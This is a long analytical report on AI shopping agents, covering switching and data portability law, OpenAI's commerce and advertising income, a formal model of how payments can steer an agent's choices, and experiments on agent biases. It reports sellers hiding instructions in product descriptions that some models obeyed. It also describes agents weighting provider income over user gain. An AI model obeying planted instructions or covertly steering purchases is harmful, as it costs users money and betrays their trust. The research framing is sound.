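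This is quick, and the user can read the text and remove anything they don't want to pass on. But the old assistant writes the description, so it may forget an allergy, misstate it or leave out a preference it follows but has never put into words. The description can't transfer a working connection to the user's calendar. The Autorité points out that a provider could also stop such exports by instructing its assistant to refuse the request.

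The copy also starts to go out of date immediately. If the user keeps both agents and gives one a new address, the other still has the old address. The Autorité therefore considers these tools useful for switching completely to a new agent, but not for using several agents at once.

Claude and Gemini both offer tools for importing memories. Every provider wants to attract new users but has little reason to make leaving easy. Competition alone may produce good import tools, but they will only work as well as the old provider allows. Easier transfers could also help the largest companies, since Google can use its import tool to attract people from a small rival as easily as from ChatGPT.

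### Legal rights to take data away

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a legal right to obtain the personal data they have provided to a company, in a format that other software can read. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically, on the basis of consent or a contract. People can also ask the company to send the data directly to another company, where this is technically feasible.

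In their guidance, Europe's data protection authorities interpret "provided" to include records of what a person did on a service, such as their search history, but not what the company inferred from those records. This distinction is awkward for an agent's memory. If the owner of the washing machine said "I hate noisy appliances", Article 20 covers the sentence. It probably doesn't cover the same conclusion if the agent worked it out from two years of purchases, even though the conclusion may be more useful than the sentence. The owner could still see the conclusion under the right of access in Article 15, but not necessarily in a form that another agent could import.

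The company normally has a month to respond, so Article 20 suits a single move between agents better than daily use of two. The user's right to take data away under the article also must not harm the rights of other people, such as friends whose information the agent has stored from reading messages.

Article 6(9) of the DMA goes further. A gatekeeper must give users, and any other company they authorise, the data they provided or generated by using the service. This access must be free, continuous and in real time. Under such a rule, a second agent could learn the new address as soon as the user told the first one. It is less clear whether the gatekeeper would have to share its own conclusions about the user.

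The main weakness of Article 6(9) is that, like the DMA's other duties, it covers only designated services, and no AI service was among them when the French opinion came out. A Google user can already use it to get their data from Google Search or YouTube, which would help a new agent learn about them. But Gmail, where many people keep their receipts, isn't a designated service. If the Commission designated ChatGPT or Muse as a virtual assistant, Article 6(9) would cover the user's activity there too.

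### Using several agents at once

People who use more than one agent are harder to lock in because they can move a single task to the better one without closing an account. The Autorité found that individuals and businesses often use several, partly because the basic versions are free and partly because different assistants are good at different things. One respondent told it that consumers could easily change provider. The opinion includes no figures on how many people use several agents or how they divide tasks between them.

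Even good figures for chat assistants might not apply to personal agents. Asking ChatGPT and Claude the same question takes only a few extra seconds, but two agents that run a household both need access to the mailbox, the calendar and a wallet. They could interfere with each other, for example by each ordering a replacement for the same broken machine. The user might also have to pay for two subscriptions. The Autorité expects that people may settle on one agent as these products offer access to more services.

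A more practical arrangement would be to keep one main agent and occasionally ask another for a second opinion. The owner of the washing machine could give a free assistant the same budget and measurements and see whether it finds a better offer. The assistant wouldn't need access to the mailbox. This check would make steering easier to notice, and it is worth five minutes for a $700 machine but not for a bottle of shampoo.

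Agents are most likely to stop comparing products when they make routine purchases. The Autorité warns that an agent with a standing order may keep buying the same product without checking whether a better or cheaper one has appeared. If the agent's first choice was biased, every renewal repeats the mistake. A provider could limit the damage by making its agent compare prices again every few months, though some people want the same product each time and would find this irritating.

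### What the Autorité recommends

The Autorité wants authorities to make full use of existing laws, and to issue guidance or consult companies before they consider new ones. It says any new legislation should come from the EU. Most respondents wanted the rules to stay stable. The Autorité cites the orders against Meta over WhatsApp as evidence that competition authorities can already act fairly quickly, though rivals in most of Europe had to wait until June for free access.

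The Autorité also asks regulators to check that people can really use an agent other than the one that came with their phone or software, and to look at how agents select and rank services. It suggests that the Commission consider designating the cloud marketplaces that distribute AI models, because small providers depend on them. It wants government experts to run more experiments on agents, and public bodies to teach people, especially the young, how agents work. Education may help people ask better questions, but it won't show them the offers an agent has left out.

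The Autorité recommends that companies give outside agents better access to their services and keep commerce standards open. Its most important recommendation on lock-in is that users should be able to change agents "without significant loss of information or functionality". This is the right goal because it covers what the new agent can do as well as the data it receives. But the Autorité only urges companies to meet it, without setting a deadline or common format, and the largest providers have the least reason to comply because they have the most users to lose.

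"Significant loss" would also need a testable definition. A regulator could take 50 routine requests that a volunteer's old agent handled correctly and give them to the new agent, with and without the volunteer's transferred data. If the new agent got 45 right with the data and only 20 without it, the transfer would have prevented most of the loss. The regulator would have to repeat the test with many volunteers. It would also have to compare the results with those of a long-standing user of the new agent, because some failures would come from a weaker model rather than missing data. The results would be a much better guide to how easily people could switch than the existence of an export button.

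## How ChatGPT earns money from shopping, and how payment can bend an agent's choices

When users can't easily leave an agent, how well it serves them depends a good deal on who pays its provider. Since September 2025, OpenAI has charged sellers a commission, withdrawn the checkout that the commission depended on, started selling adverts and offered its agents to paying subscribers.

### The checkout that few people used

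On 29 September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, one item at a time. The seller shipped the goods, handled returns and paid OpenAI "a small fee" on each completed purchase. *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement, gives no percentage. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI refunded the fee if the buyer returned the product, and expected paid placement to follow eventually.

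OpenAI's two statements about ranking don't quite fit together. It said it ranked products purely on relevance, and that neither the fee nor Instant Checkout gave a product any advantage. But it also said that when several sellers offered the same product, it considered whether each had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, availability, quality and whether the seller was the main one for that product. OpenAI said it did this to give users a better experience, and buying inside the chat may well have been easier. An outsider couldn't separate that motive from the commercial one, because the sellers that had enabled Instant Checkout were also the ones that paid the fee.

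The conflict hardly mattered in practice because few sellers took part. OpenAI had announced that more than a million Shopify merchants would join soon, but in March 2026 Shopify's president said that only about a dozen were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) cites a report that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't buy them there. Walmart found that shoppers inside ChatGPT were about a third as likely to buy as those ChatGPT sent to its website (Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026)). Some of that gap may exist because people who click through to Walmart's site are probably closer to buying.

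OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 24 March, gave a different explanation. It said Instant Checkout had been too inflexible, and that merchants could use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. Retailers such as Target and Best Buy now send ChatGPT their product data. Walmart has its own app inside ChatGPT, with its own payments and loyalty scheme. OpenAI gave up its first source of income from sellers because it produced few sales, and nobody learned whether a successful commission would have biased ChatGPT's results.

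### Adverts beside the answer

By then OpenAI also had income from adverts, which it began testing in the US on 9 February 2026 for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. By August it had extended them to the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to adverts, so someone looking for recipes may see an advert for a meal kit. Free users can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

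In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that adverts don't influence what ChatGPT recommends. OpenAI labels adverts as sponsored and places them apart from the answer. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an advert but have no access to anyone's chats. OpenAI also keeps adverts away from topics such as health and politics.

OpenAI reported in March that adverts had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This is good evidence that the adverts didn't put people off, but not that the answers were independent, because users would go on trusting biased answers if they couldn't see the bias. A better test of independence would be to ask ChatGPT for the same products in a country before and after adverts arrive there, and see whether the companies that advertise appear more often afterwards. There is no evidence so far that they do.

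### What OpenAI offers in December 2026

Dots, the agent that can buy things for people, is included only in plans without adverts, from the $20 Plus plan upwards. Keeping adverts separate from the agent protects Dots users more than any promise about ranking, but it is a pricing decision that OpenAI could change.

The company has reasons to consider that. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise the $20 billion it wants from investors. OpenAI has also said it will add new advertising formats and ways to buy adverts. Inquisitr reports that Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's monetisation and payments products, described ChatGPT Wallet as "the next step" after helping people find products.

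OpenAI launched the wallet in November for American Pro subscribers. Shops keep control of prices, returns and customer service, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI earns anything when a dot pays with the wallet. OpenAI also serves sellers, and its index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, lists one on how a business can set up an agent in ChatGPT to answer its customers.

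Amazon agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. The investment gives Amazon a financial interest in OpenAI's success, but it doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI earns more when a user buys from Amazon. Despite the investment, Amazon was working to block OpenAI's agents this autumn.

### Four ways to pay for an agent

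| Source of income | What earns the provider more | How this could hurt the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscription | Users who keep paying, and tasks that need little computing | The agent searches less thoroughly, or the provider makes leaving difficult |
| Commission | Completed purchases, especially those with a high fee | The agent favours sellers that pay more, or buys when waiting would be better |
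| Advertising | Attention from people who are about to spend money | The user spends longer choosing, or adverts start to affect the choice |
| Sale of own products | Purchases from the provider's own shop | The agent passes over better offers from competitors |

A subscription comes closest to making the user the customer, but the provider still saves money when the agent checks fewer shops. The user pays the same whether the agent checks five shops or fifty, and the provider pays for the computing. OpenAI already sends some of its dots' tasks to cheaper models. This is sensible if the results are as good, but a user whose agent checked only five shops won't know what the others were charging.

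A provider could also earn more from sellers' commissions than from a user's subscription. At a 2% commission, the user would have to buy $1,000 worth of goods a month to match a $20 monthly subscription. At 10%, $200 would be enough, which is roughly one average Muse purchase.

Advertising suits a chatbot better than an agent that shops on its own. A person reading an answer about kettles may notice a sponsored kettle beside it. If the agent buys the kettle while its user is asleep, nobody sees the advert. Amazon has this problem with other companies' agents, and a provider that depended on adverts would have it with its own. The provider could charge users more, accept less income, or let companies pay to influence the agent's choice. The more users delegate, the stronger the provider's incentive to stop keeping adverts separate from answers.

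A provider gains the most from a sale when the product is its own, because it keeps the whole profit instead of receiving part of another seller's profit as a commission. This is the self-preferencing problem from the Google Shopping case.

### A model of steering

Suppose an agent gives each option a score:

(1 − λ)u + λk

Here u is the user's gain, which is the product's value to them minus its price, and k is the payment the provider receives from the sale. λ (lambda) is the weight the agent puts on that payment, from 0 if it considers only the user to 1 if it considers only the provider. The agent picks the option with the highest score.

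Option A gives the user a gain of $20 and pays the provider $2. Option B gives the user $14 and pays the provider $9. Their scores are:

A: 20(1 − λ) + 2λ = 20 − 18λ

B: 14(1 − λ) + 9λ = 14 − 5λ

B scores higher when 13λ is more than 6, so the agent switches to B once λ exceeds 6/13, or about 0.46. The user then loses $6 and the provider gains $7.

For any two options, the agent switches when its weight on payment reaches the user's loss divided by the sum of that loss and the provider's extra payment. If B were only $1 worse for the user, the agent would switch at 1/8, or 0.125. An agent that puts a small weight on payment will therefore avoid bad products but favour paying sellers in close calls. Each user loses little, but a washing machine maker that loses every close call could lose most of its orders. OpenAI's rule about Instant Checkout applied to choices between sellers of the same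 product, which are the closest calls.

An agent may behave as if it had a positive λ even if nobody wrote λ into its software. This could happen if the provider trains the agent to complete more purchases or judges its ranking team by revenue. The company could then say truthfully that no rule favours paying sellers.

Sellers can also change k. If B's seller makes $15 on each sale before paying the provider, it could offer up to $15, which would lower the tipping point to 6/19, or about 0.32. The sellers with the largest profit on each sale can afford the largest payments, and often that profit is large because the price is high. *Paying for Prominence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2011) finds this pattern in a model where a salesman on commission promotes the product that pays him the most, and uninformed customers end up with the more expensive one. When sellers instead compete for attention by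 advertising prices on a comparison site, shoppers look at the cheapest product first. An agent could work either way, depending on what its provider rewards.

### Why equal commissions don't solve everything

If both sellers pay $5, the payments add the same amount to each side of the comparison. The agent then chooses A at any λ below 1, because A is better for the user, and is indifferent when λ is exactly 1.

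The payments have to be equal in dollars, though, and most commissions are percentages. At 10%, a $700 washing machine earns the provider $70 and a $500 machine earns it $50. Suppose the cheaper machine is worth $6 more to the user after allowing for the price. The agent would still pick the more expensive one if λ exceeded 6/26, or about 0.23. Charging every seller the same rate would be fairer to sellers than secret deals, but it would still give Meta's or Tencent's agents a reason to prefer expensive products.

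Even a flat fee can cost the user money. Suppose the provider starts charging each seller $5. If both sellers raise their prices by $5, the user's gain from A falls from $20 to $15. The agent still makes the right choice, but the user loses $5, almost as much as the $6 lost to steering in the first example.

How much of the fee sellers pass on to buyers depends on how hard sellers compete and what the agent saves them. A shop that spends $10 on search adverts for every sale might pay an agent $5 instead without needing to raise its prices. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it told users that the fee didn't affect their prices. This was probably true, since so few sellers paid it, but a shop that got a third of its orders through an agent would have to recover the cost somewhere.

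Shops could charge less on their own websites, so that only people who use the agent pay for it. The agent's provider could forbid this in its contracts with shops. People who never use the agent would then help pay for it through higher prices.

### When steering pays

A provider that cares only about profit still has some reason to serve its users, because unhappy users leave. Suppose each dollar the user loses costs the provider c dollars in future business. The provider then behaves as if λ were 1/(1 + c). In the example, choosing B earns the agent $7 more and costs the user $6, so steering the user to B is profitable if c is less than 7/6, or about $1.17. If the user never notices the loss, c is zero and the agent picks whichever option pays the provider most.

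If a subscriber is worth $140 in future profit, taking an extra $7 makes sense only if it carries less than a 5% chance of losing that subscriber. For a free user worth $14, the provider could accept a chance of up to 50%. These figures are invented, but a subscription gives users some protection, even if the provider also takes commissions, because the provider loses more when a subscriber leaves. That protection is weaker when switching providers is difficult, because a user who notices the loss may stay anyway.

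Hagiu and Jullien (2011) studied a similar trade-off in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*. In their model, an intermediary can make people look at more shops than they want to, as a shopping centre does when it puts the popular stores far apart. It loses some visitors but earns more from the rest. The intermediary may also divert shoppers this way to influence the prices shops set.

In a later paper, *Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (2014), Hagiu and Jullien found that competition from a second platform can reduce diversion, but can also increase it if the two platforms are very similar. They also found that platforms that could charge users for access had less reason to divert them than platforms that couldn't. By this reasoning, Dots users are better off than they would be with a free agent, at least while their subscriptions bring in more money than sellers do.

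Reputation works best where users can judge the result. Guests can tell that a hotel was dirty, but few buyers find out that another washing machine would have lasted four years longer. A provider could therefore steer the choice of washing machine for a long time before its reputation suffered. Reviewers and consumer groups could detect such steering by comparing many purchases, which a single user can't do.

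An agent's bias towards a seller can occasionally help users. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, distinguish cases where a seller's interests conflict with its customers' from cases where they align. They usually conflict over price, since a higher price earns the seller more per customer and leaves the customer with less. A seller that the agent favours can then offer a worse deal and still get the sale. Interests can align when a seller invests in quality. For example, a streaming service might be able to spend a fixed sum on better programmes and earn more from each subscriber as a result. If an agent sends it more subscribers, the investment becomes more profitable, and the service may improve. Most purchases discussed here are closer to the case where interests conflict, because shops can change prices quickly and the agent is choosing among finished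 products.

### What disclosure does

If users learn that B pays the provider $9 and A pays $2, they can be suspicious when the agent recommends B. A general notice that the provider "may earn a commission" is much less useful, because it would appear beside both. Users need to know how the payments differ and what the agent would have chosen without them.

Inderst and Ottaviani examined financial advisers in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012). If customers naively believe that advice is unbiased, sellers can exploit them through high prices and high commissions. Disclosure protects these customers and competition also helps, but sellers have little reason to teach them to be wary. If customers are already wary, a commission can be useful because it can reward the adviser for finding out which product suits them. Banning it could lead the adviser to make less effort. Commissions might similarly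 lead an AI agent's provider to spend more on computing to find suitable products.

In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, also from 2012, Inderst and Ottaviani add that a seller with low costs can afford to pay more commission. Payments may therefore push advice towards the more efficient seller, and compulsory disclosure or a cap on commissions could weaken that effect. That is a good reason for caution about banning every payment, though the user gains little if the efficient seller keeps the savings.

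Both papers assume that the customer hears the advice and then decides. A user whose agent buys shampoo every month may never read the explanation. For those purchases, disclosure would help mainly if the user's own software, a regulator or a consumer group read the records. A person choosing a $700 machine from a list of three is more likely to use the information, if it appears before they approve the payment.

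### Prices for one buyer

An agent may know roughly how much its user is prepared to spend. In October 2026 OpenAI extended Finances, a ChatGPT feature that connects to people's bank accounts, to free users in the US. Plus and Pro subscribers there can also add their credit scores. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can help plan major purchases but "is not a fiduciary" (someone legally required to put a client's interests first). OpenAI also says in *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch announcement for Dots, that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

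A shop that had such information could charge each customer a different price. Suppose a washing machine costs a shop $450, and three buyers would pay up to $700, $600 and $500 for it. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $600. It sells two machines for a profit of $300, and the first buyer pays $100 less than their limit. The third buyer doesn't buy one. If the shop knows each buyer's limit, it can charge them $700, $600 and $500. It then sells all three machines for a profit of $450, but every buyer pays their full limit.

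Personal prices benefit the third buyer here, who gets a washing machine. If the shop charged that buyer $480 to be sure of the sale, the buyer would also be $20 better off. Competition could change the result even more, because a second shop with the same costs could offer the first buyer $650, and the two would undercut each other until the price was close to $450. An agent can create this competition by asking several shops for a price, provided it doesn't reveal the most its user would pay.

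In 2025 OpenAI promised that shops using Instant Checkout would get only the information they needed to complete an order. It now plans to add "personalization" to the protocol through which shops send ChatGPT their product data. This might mean showing people clothes in their size, or one day charging people different prices. Customers who link a Walmart account already tell Walmart who they are, usually to get something in return, such as loyalty benefits.

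Personalised steering would be harder to notice than personalised prices. The agent could show a $700 machine to a user with a large bank balance and a $550 machine to their neighbour, while each shop charged everyone the same. If the neighbours compared prices for either machine, they would find no difference. The provider could also vary λ, putting more weight on its own payment for users who approve everything within seconds and less for those who check other shops.

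There is no evidence that OpenAI does either of these things, and showing people products they can afford is part of an agent's job. Someone who suspected steering could use an account with no bank connection or history to ask for the same kind of machine. If the agent then recommended a cheaper one, that would be worth investigating, but the reason might only be that the new account had no record of their preference for a quiet machine.

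## Experiments with shopping agents on bias, manipulation and persuasion

The steering formula assumes that an agent knows what each product is worth to its user, so only the provider's income can bias its choices. Real agents also make mistakes unrelated to that income. Researchers have measured these mistakes in simulated shops, and have run separate experiments on how much chatbots can influence people's choices. Agents mostly do what users ask, but the order in which a shop lists its products can change what the agents buy. In one trial with real goods, people with a weaker agent got worse deals but rated them as fair as people with a stronger agent rated theirs.

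### What agents pick when nobody steers them

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a simulated shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). It shows an agent eight listings taken from Amazon, all for one kind of product, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot and a request to choose something that would suit a typical person, then puts one product in the basket. Everything it needs is on that page, so the experiment tests how the agent chooses, not how it searches.

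For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, made small changes to prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and gave some products a label at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or a warning that only a few were left. Because the labels were random, any extra sales must come from the label and not from the product's quality. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models that are now more than a year old.

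The three models would produce quite different markets. When only the products' positions varied, Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Some brands of stapler, including Amazon's own, never sold. The models aren't necessarily biased, because the request was vague and they can reasonably disagree about what suits a typical person. Real users would also mention preferences, which would spread purchases over more products.

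Allouah and colleagues used a conditional logit, a standard model of choice, to separate the causes. The model gives each product a score that adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating, reviews and general appeal. A product's chance of being chosen is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. For Claude, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of being chosen by about 2.9. The label would therefore raise a product with a 10% chance from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 2.9 to 9, a 24% chance. The same label would raise that product's chance to 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini.

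The "Sponsored" label lowered the 10% to 8% or 9%. The agents therefore penalised adverts slightly and strongly favoured products the shop recommended, though a shop can have a commercial interest in both. If agents reduce a shop's advertising income, the shop could recover some of it by favouring profitable products in its recommendations.

A product's position on the page also had a large effect. If all eight products were identical, Claude would choose the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time and the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain ranked list of product data, which is closer to what an agent receives through a commerce protocol.

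In other ways the agents shopped sensibly. They preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed, and they were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. The newest models almost never failed when the user specified a budget, colour or brand. But GPT-4.1 overlooked the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the discount was small, and Claude overlooked a slightly higher rating 29% of the time. Missing a 1% discount on a $700 washing machine costs the user $7, but the seller that offered it loses the sale.

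### How one popular agent spreads a bias

The ACES estimates can also show what would happen if everyone used the same agent. Suppose again that all eight products are identical. An unbiased agent would take half of its purchases from the top row and a quarter from each column. The published coefficients imply the following shares instead:

| Agent | Top row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
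| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 51% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 22% | 14% | 34% | 29% |
| A third of shoppers using each | 70% | 29% | 22% | 27% | 22% |

If everyone uses GPT-4.1, the first column gets half of sales. If shoppers divide equally among the three agents, each column gets between 22% and 29%, because the agents' column biases differ and largely cancel out. But all three agents favour the top row, so using a mixture hardly helps the products below it. People also tend to buy what a shop lists first, so the agents' preference for the top row may be no worse than the human bias it replaces.

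An update to a popular agent can also shift sales across a whole market. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and a large share of purchases moved between products. A stapler maker that got most of its orders through that agent could lose much of its business overnight without changing its price or its product.

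Position bias may be weaker in some agents than in people. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 sessions with five AI models and compared the results with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did and were less deterred by a low rank. Unlike people, they tended to neglect the middle of the list, but every model that did so improved when it reasoned for longer. A provider can therefore reduce this bias by paying for more computing.

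### Agents that accept the first offer

ACES has no agents on the sellers' side. Microsoft researchers included them in a simulated market where a customer's agent can question restaurants' or building contractors' agents before it orders. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want a particular dish and a place with live music. If the order met every requirement, the customer gained the value of the meal minus its price. Otherwise, the customer paid the full price and got no value from the meal.

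The results include some of the better evidence that delegation can serve users well. When the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome. They did worse with ordinary text search, but the leading models still beat a rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right menu. That rule ignores amenities such as live music, which the agents could ask about.

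But the agents rarely waited to compare offers. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A caterer in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. The market's owner could remove this advantage by holding all proposals until a deadline, though buyers would have to wait briefly.

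More choice also made the outcome worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result suggests. Bansal and colleagues think the experiment's design may have contributed to the declines, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses has more text to keep track of and is more likely to receive a poor offer first.

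### Shops that push certain products

Newer models don't solve the problem when the shop favours certain products. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, tested 2026 models in nine imitation marketplaces selling things like groceries, trainers and holiday lodging. Each of the 52 main tasks had exactly one best product for the user. Each marketplace had two versions with the same products, prices and facts. One was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placements, rankings that favoured certain products, preselected extras and costs that appeared late. The second version made no false statements about the products, but it never promoted the best one.

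Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the shops that steered them. The most robust of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. The figures don't show how much money users would lose, since buying the second-best product counts as a failure. Few real shops would use every technique at once, but sponsored placement alone caused much of the drop in the general store. Sol chose correctly there every time without steering, 63.3% of the time with sponsored placement alone, and 51.7% of the time with all eight techniques.

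A follow-up test that moved one inferior product to a sponsored place near the top of the results suggests why. Agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs when it was in its normal place, but never bought it. After the move, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The prominent position changed how they judged the product as well as how often they looked at it. This is consistent with the ACES finding that a "Sponsored" label slightly lowers sales, because ACES tested the label separately from the position. Sellers that buy an advert get both, and the position raises sales far more than the label lowers them.

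Results were worse in a larger shop. With 2,112 products on 88 pages, Sol at a high reasoning setting found the best product in 90% of neutral runs. When the shop steered the agent, Sol failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page. The wording of the request also mattered more than it should. When a user asked for a laptop that was light and had a long battery life, without ranking the two, the agent usually bought the laptop that was best on whichever quality the user mentioned first.

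Both longer reasoning and better tools helped. In the general store, which had about 70 products per task, longer reasoning raised Sol's success rate from 51.7% to 90.0%. For the large shop, Li and colleagues added a written record of the user's wishes, which the agent couldn't change, and a tool for checking the evidence before it bought anything. The success rate rose from zero to 80%, compared with only 13.3% when the agent received much the same advice as a written instruction. The extra tools made agents take about 2.6 times as long, so a provider that charges a fixed monthly price has a reason to leave them out.

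### Sellers that write for agents

A seller can influence a shopping agent by rewording a product description, without controlling the shop. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model a product's description and its competitors' market shares, and asked for a version that would appeal more to shopping agents without inventing any features. They ran the same 200 shopping trips with the old description and the new one. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

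The effects varied widely around the average. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. A new description may help users if it states useful facts more clearly. But the products here stayed the same, so another seller lost sales to the mousepad because of wording alone. Only one seller at a time rewrote its description in the experiment. If all sellers did, the gains might cancel out, and each would still have to pay for new descriptions whenever a popular agent changed.

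Magentic Marketplace tested how well shopping agents resist sellers who cheat by inventing awards and customer reviews, spreading scares about competitors' hygiene, or hiding text in their descriptions that imitates an official instruction to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the most forceful hidden instructions. GPT-4o and two small models that anyone can download often sent every payment to the business that planted such instructions. People who run a small model on their own device for privacy may therefore be easier to cheat.

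Sellers may also learn about a user from the questions the user's agent asks. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones in 720 conversations with a seller's agent. In half the conversations, they gave the buying agent a description of its user, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. In the other half, they gave it a budget between $50 and $500 and told it to keep the amount secret. A third AI then read each conversation and estimated the most the user would pay.

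The agent kept budgets secret fairly well. When the user's true limit rose by $100, the estimate of it rose by only about $21. When the agent had a description of the user instead, the estimate rose by the full $100, because the agent asked the questions that such a person would ask. The estimates barely changed when the researchers deleted every clue to the user's job and lifestyle from the conversations. Telling the agent not to discuss money wouldn't prevent this, because the agent reveals the limit without mentioning money.

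The experiment probably overstates the danger. The researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular limit, so the seller's side only had to recognise a stereotype. A real consultant might be saving for a house and want the $50 headphones. The agent could then create a different problem by leading the seller to recommend a more expensive pair.

### When a shop and its sellers exploit the same agent

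Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, examines what happens when a platform and its sellers each discover a shopping agent's weaknesses. The platform controls the ranking and the sellers control the descriptions. Both can find the weaknesses by trial and error, without knowing anything about AI. If the platform sells its top places and the agent keeps buying from them, the platform earns more and continues to sell them. If a seller adds persuasive phrases and wins more orders, it adds more. Affonso calls this collusion tacit because the platform and sellers together harm the customer without agreeing to, and vertical because they do different jobs, unlike competitors who fix prices.

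His simulation has one platform, six sellers of differing quality and one agent, which scores each product as

αq − βp + B

where q is quality, p is price, and α and β are the weights the agent puts on them. B is the bias, which depends on the product's position, badges, description and any decoy next to it. The customer's real gain is just quality minus price. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and the sellers try different strategies and repeat the profitable ones, while the agent never changes. Affonso set the size of its biases to match earlier measurements, including those from ACES.

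Compared with a market that ranked products by quality and had no manipulation, customers' gains fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned, rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, and fell by 37.1% when both learned. If the two separate effects had added up, the combined loss would have been 17.4%.

Sellers' manipulation can help customers because better sellers in the model earn more on each sale and can spend more on their descriptions. As long as the platform ranks by quality, their persuasion mostly sends customers to good products. But if the platform sells its top places, a poor seller can buy the position where persuasion works best. Manipulation still helped customers when bids counted for two thirds of the ranking, and did great harm only when bids counted for all of it. This sudden switch may well depend on details of the model, but it suggests that even a partial link between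 rank and quality could protect customers.

"Collusion" is a strong word for companies that respond separately to the same opportunity, and competition law would probably need a different theory to apply to them. The simulation also has no actual AI model, rival platform or customers who can leave. Its most useful result may be that, without position bias, manipulated descriptions alone no longer hurt customers. The company that makes the agent could therefore fix much of the problem by removing that bias. An independent provider competing for users has a reason to do this, but a company that runs both the shop and the agent has less reason because it would lose income from its top positions.

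### Showing two products or choosing one

Fixing an agent's biases wouldn't guarantee a good purchase, because people also have biases when they make the final choice. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model, not an experiment, to compare an assistant that recommends the two best products for a person with an agent that picks the best one itself. Both have exact information about what the person values and neither favours a paying seller, so the model isolates the effect of who makes the final comparison.

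In the model, people pay too much attention to whichever difference stands out. This can hurt them, as in an invented example where washing machine A is worth $1,000 to a shopper and costs $600. The shop's only other machine is much worse, so quality stands out and the shopper buys A, for a gain of $400. An assistant then finds machine B elsewhere, worth $900 and priced at $510, and the competition lowers the price of A to $580.

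The assistant correctly ranks A first, because A now offers a gain of $420 and B offers $390. But the two machines are similar in quality, so the price difference stands out. If the shopper gives the $100 difference in quality only half its proper weight, it seems worth $50, which is less than the $70 saved by buying B, and the shopper picks B. The shopper's gain falls from $400 to $390, even though A is still available and has become cheaper. An agent that chose for the shopper would have bought A.

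Guo and colleagues call this an alignment paradox. It hurts some shoppers even in cases where shoppers as a group gain. The paradox is a reason to let an agent choose, but doing so can cause a different loss. When shoppers pay too little attention to quality, the makers of better products have to keep their prices down. An agent that gives quality its full weight removes this pressure, so those makers can sometimes charge more. Whether users gain overall depends on the products for sale and on how sellers set their prices. The result also assumes a perfectly loyal agent. If the provider might be steering purchases, a shortlist at least lets the user compare options.

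### What an imitation shop leaves out

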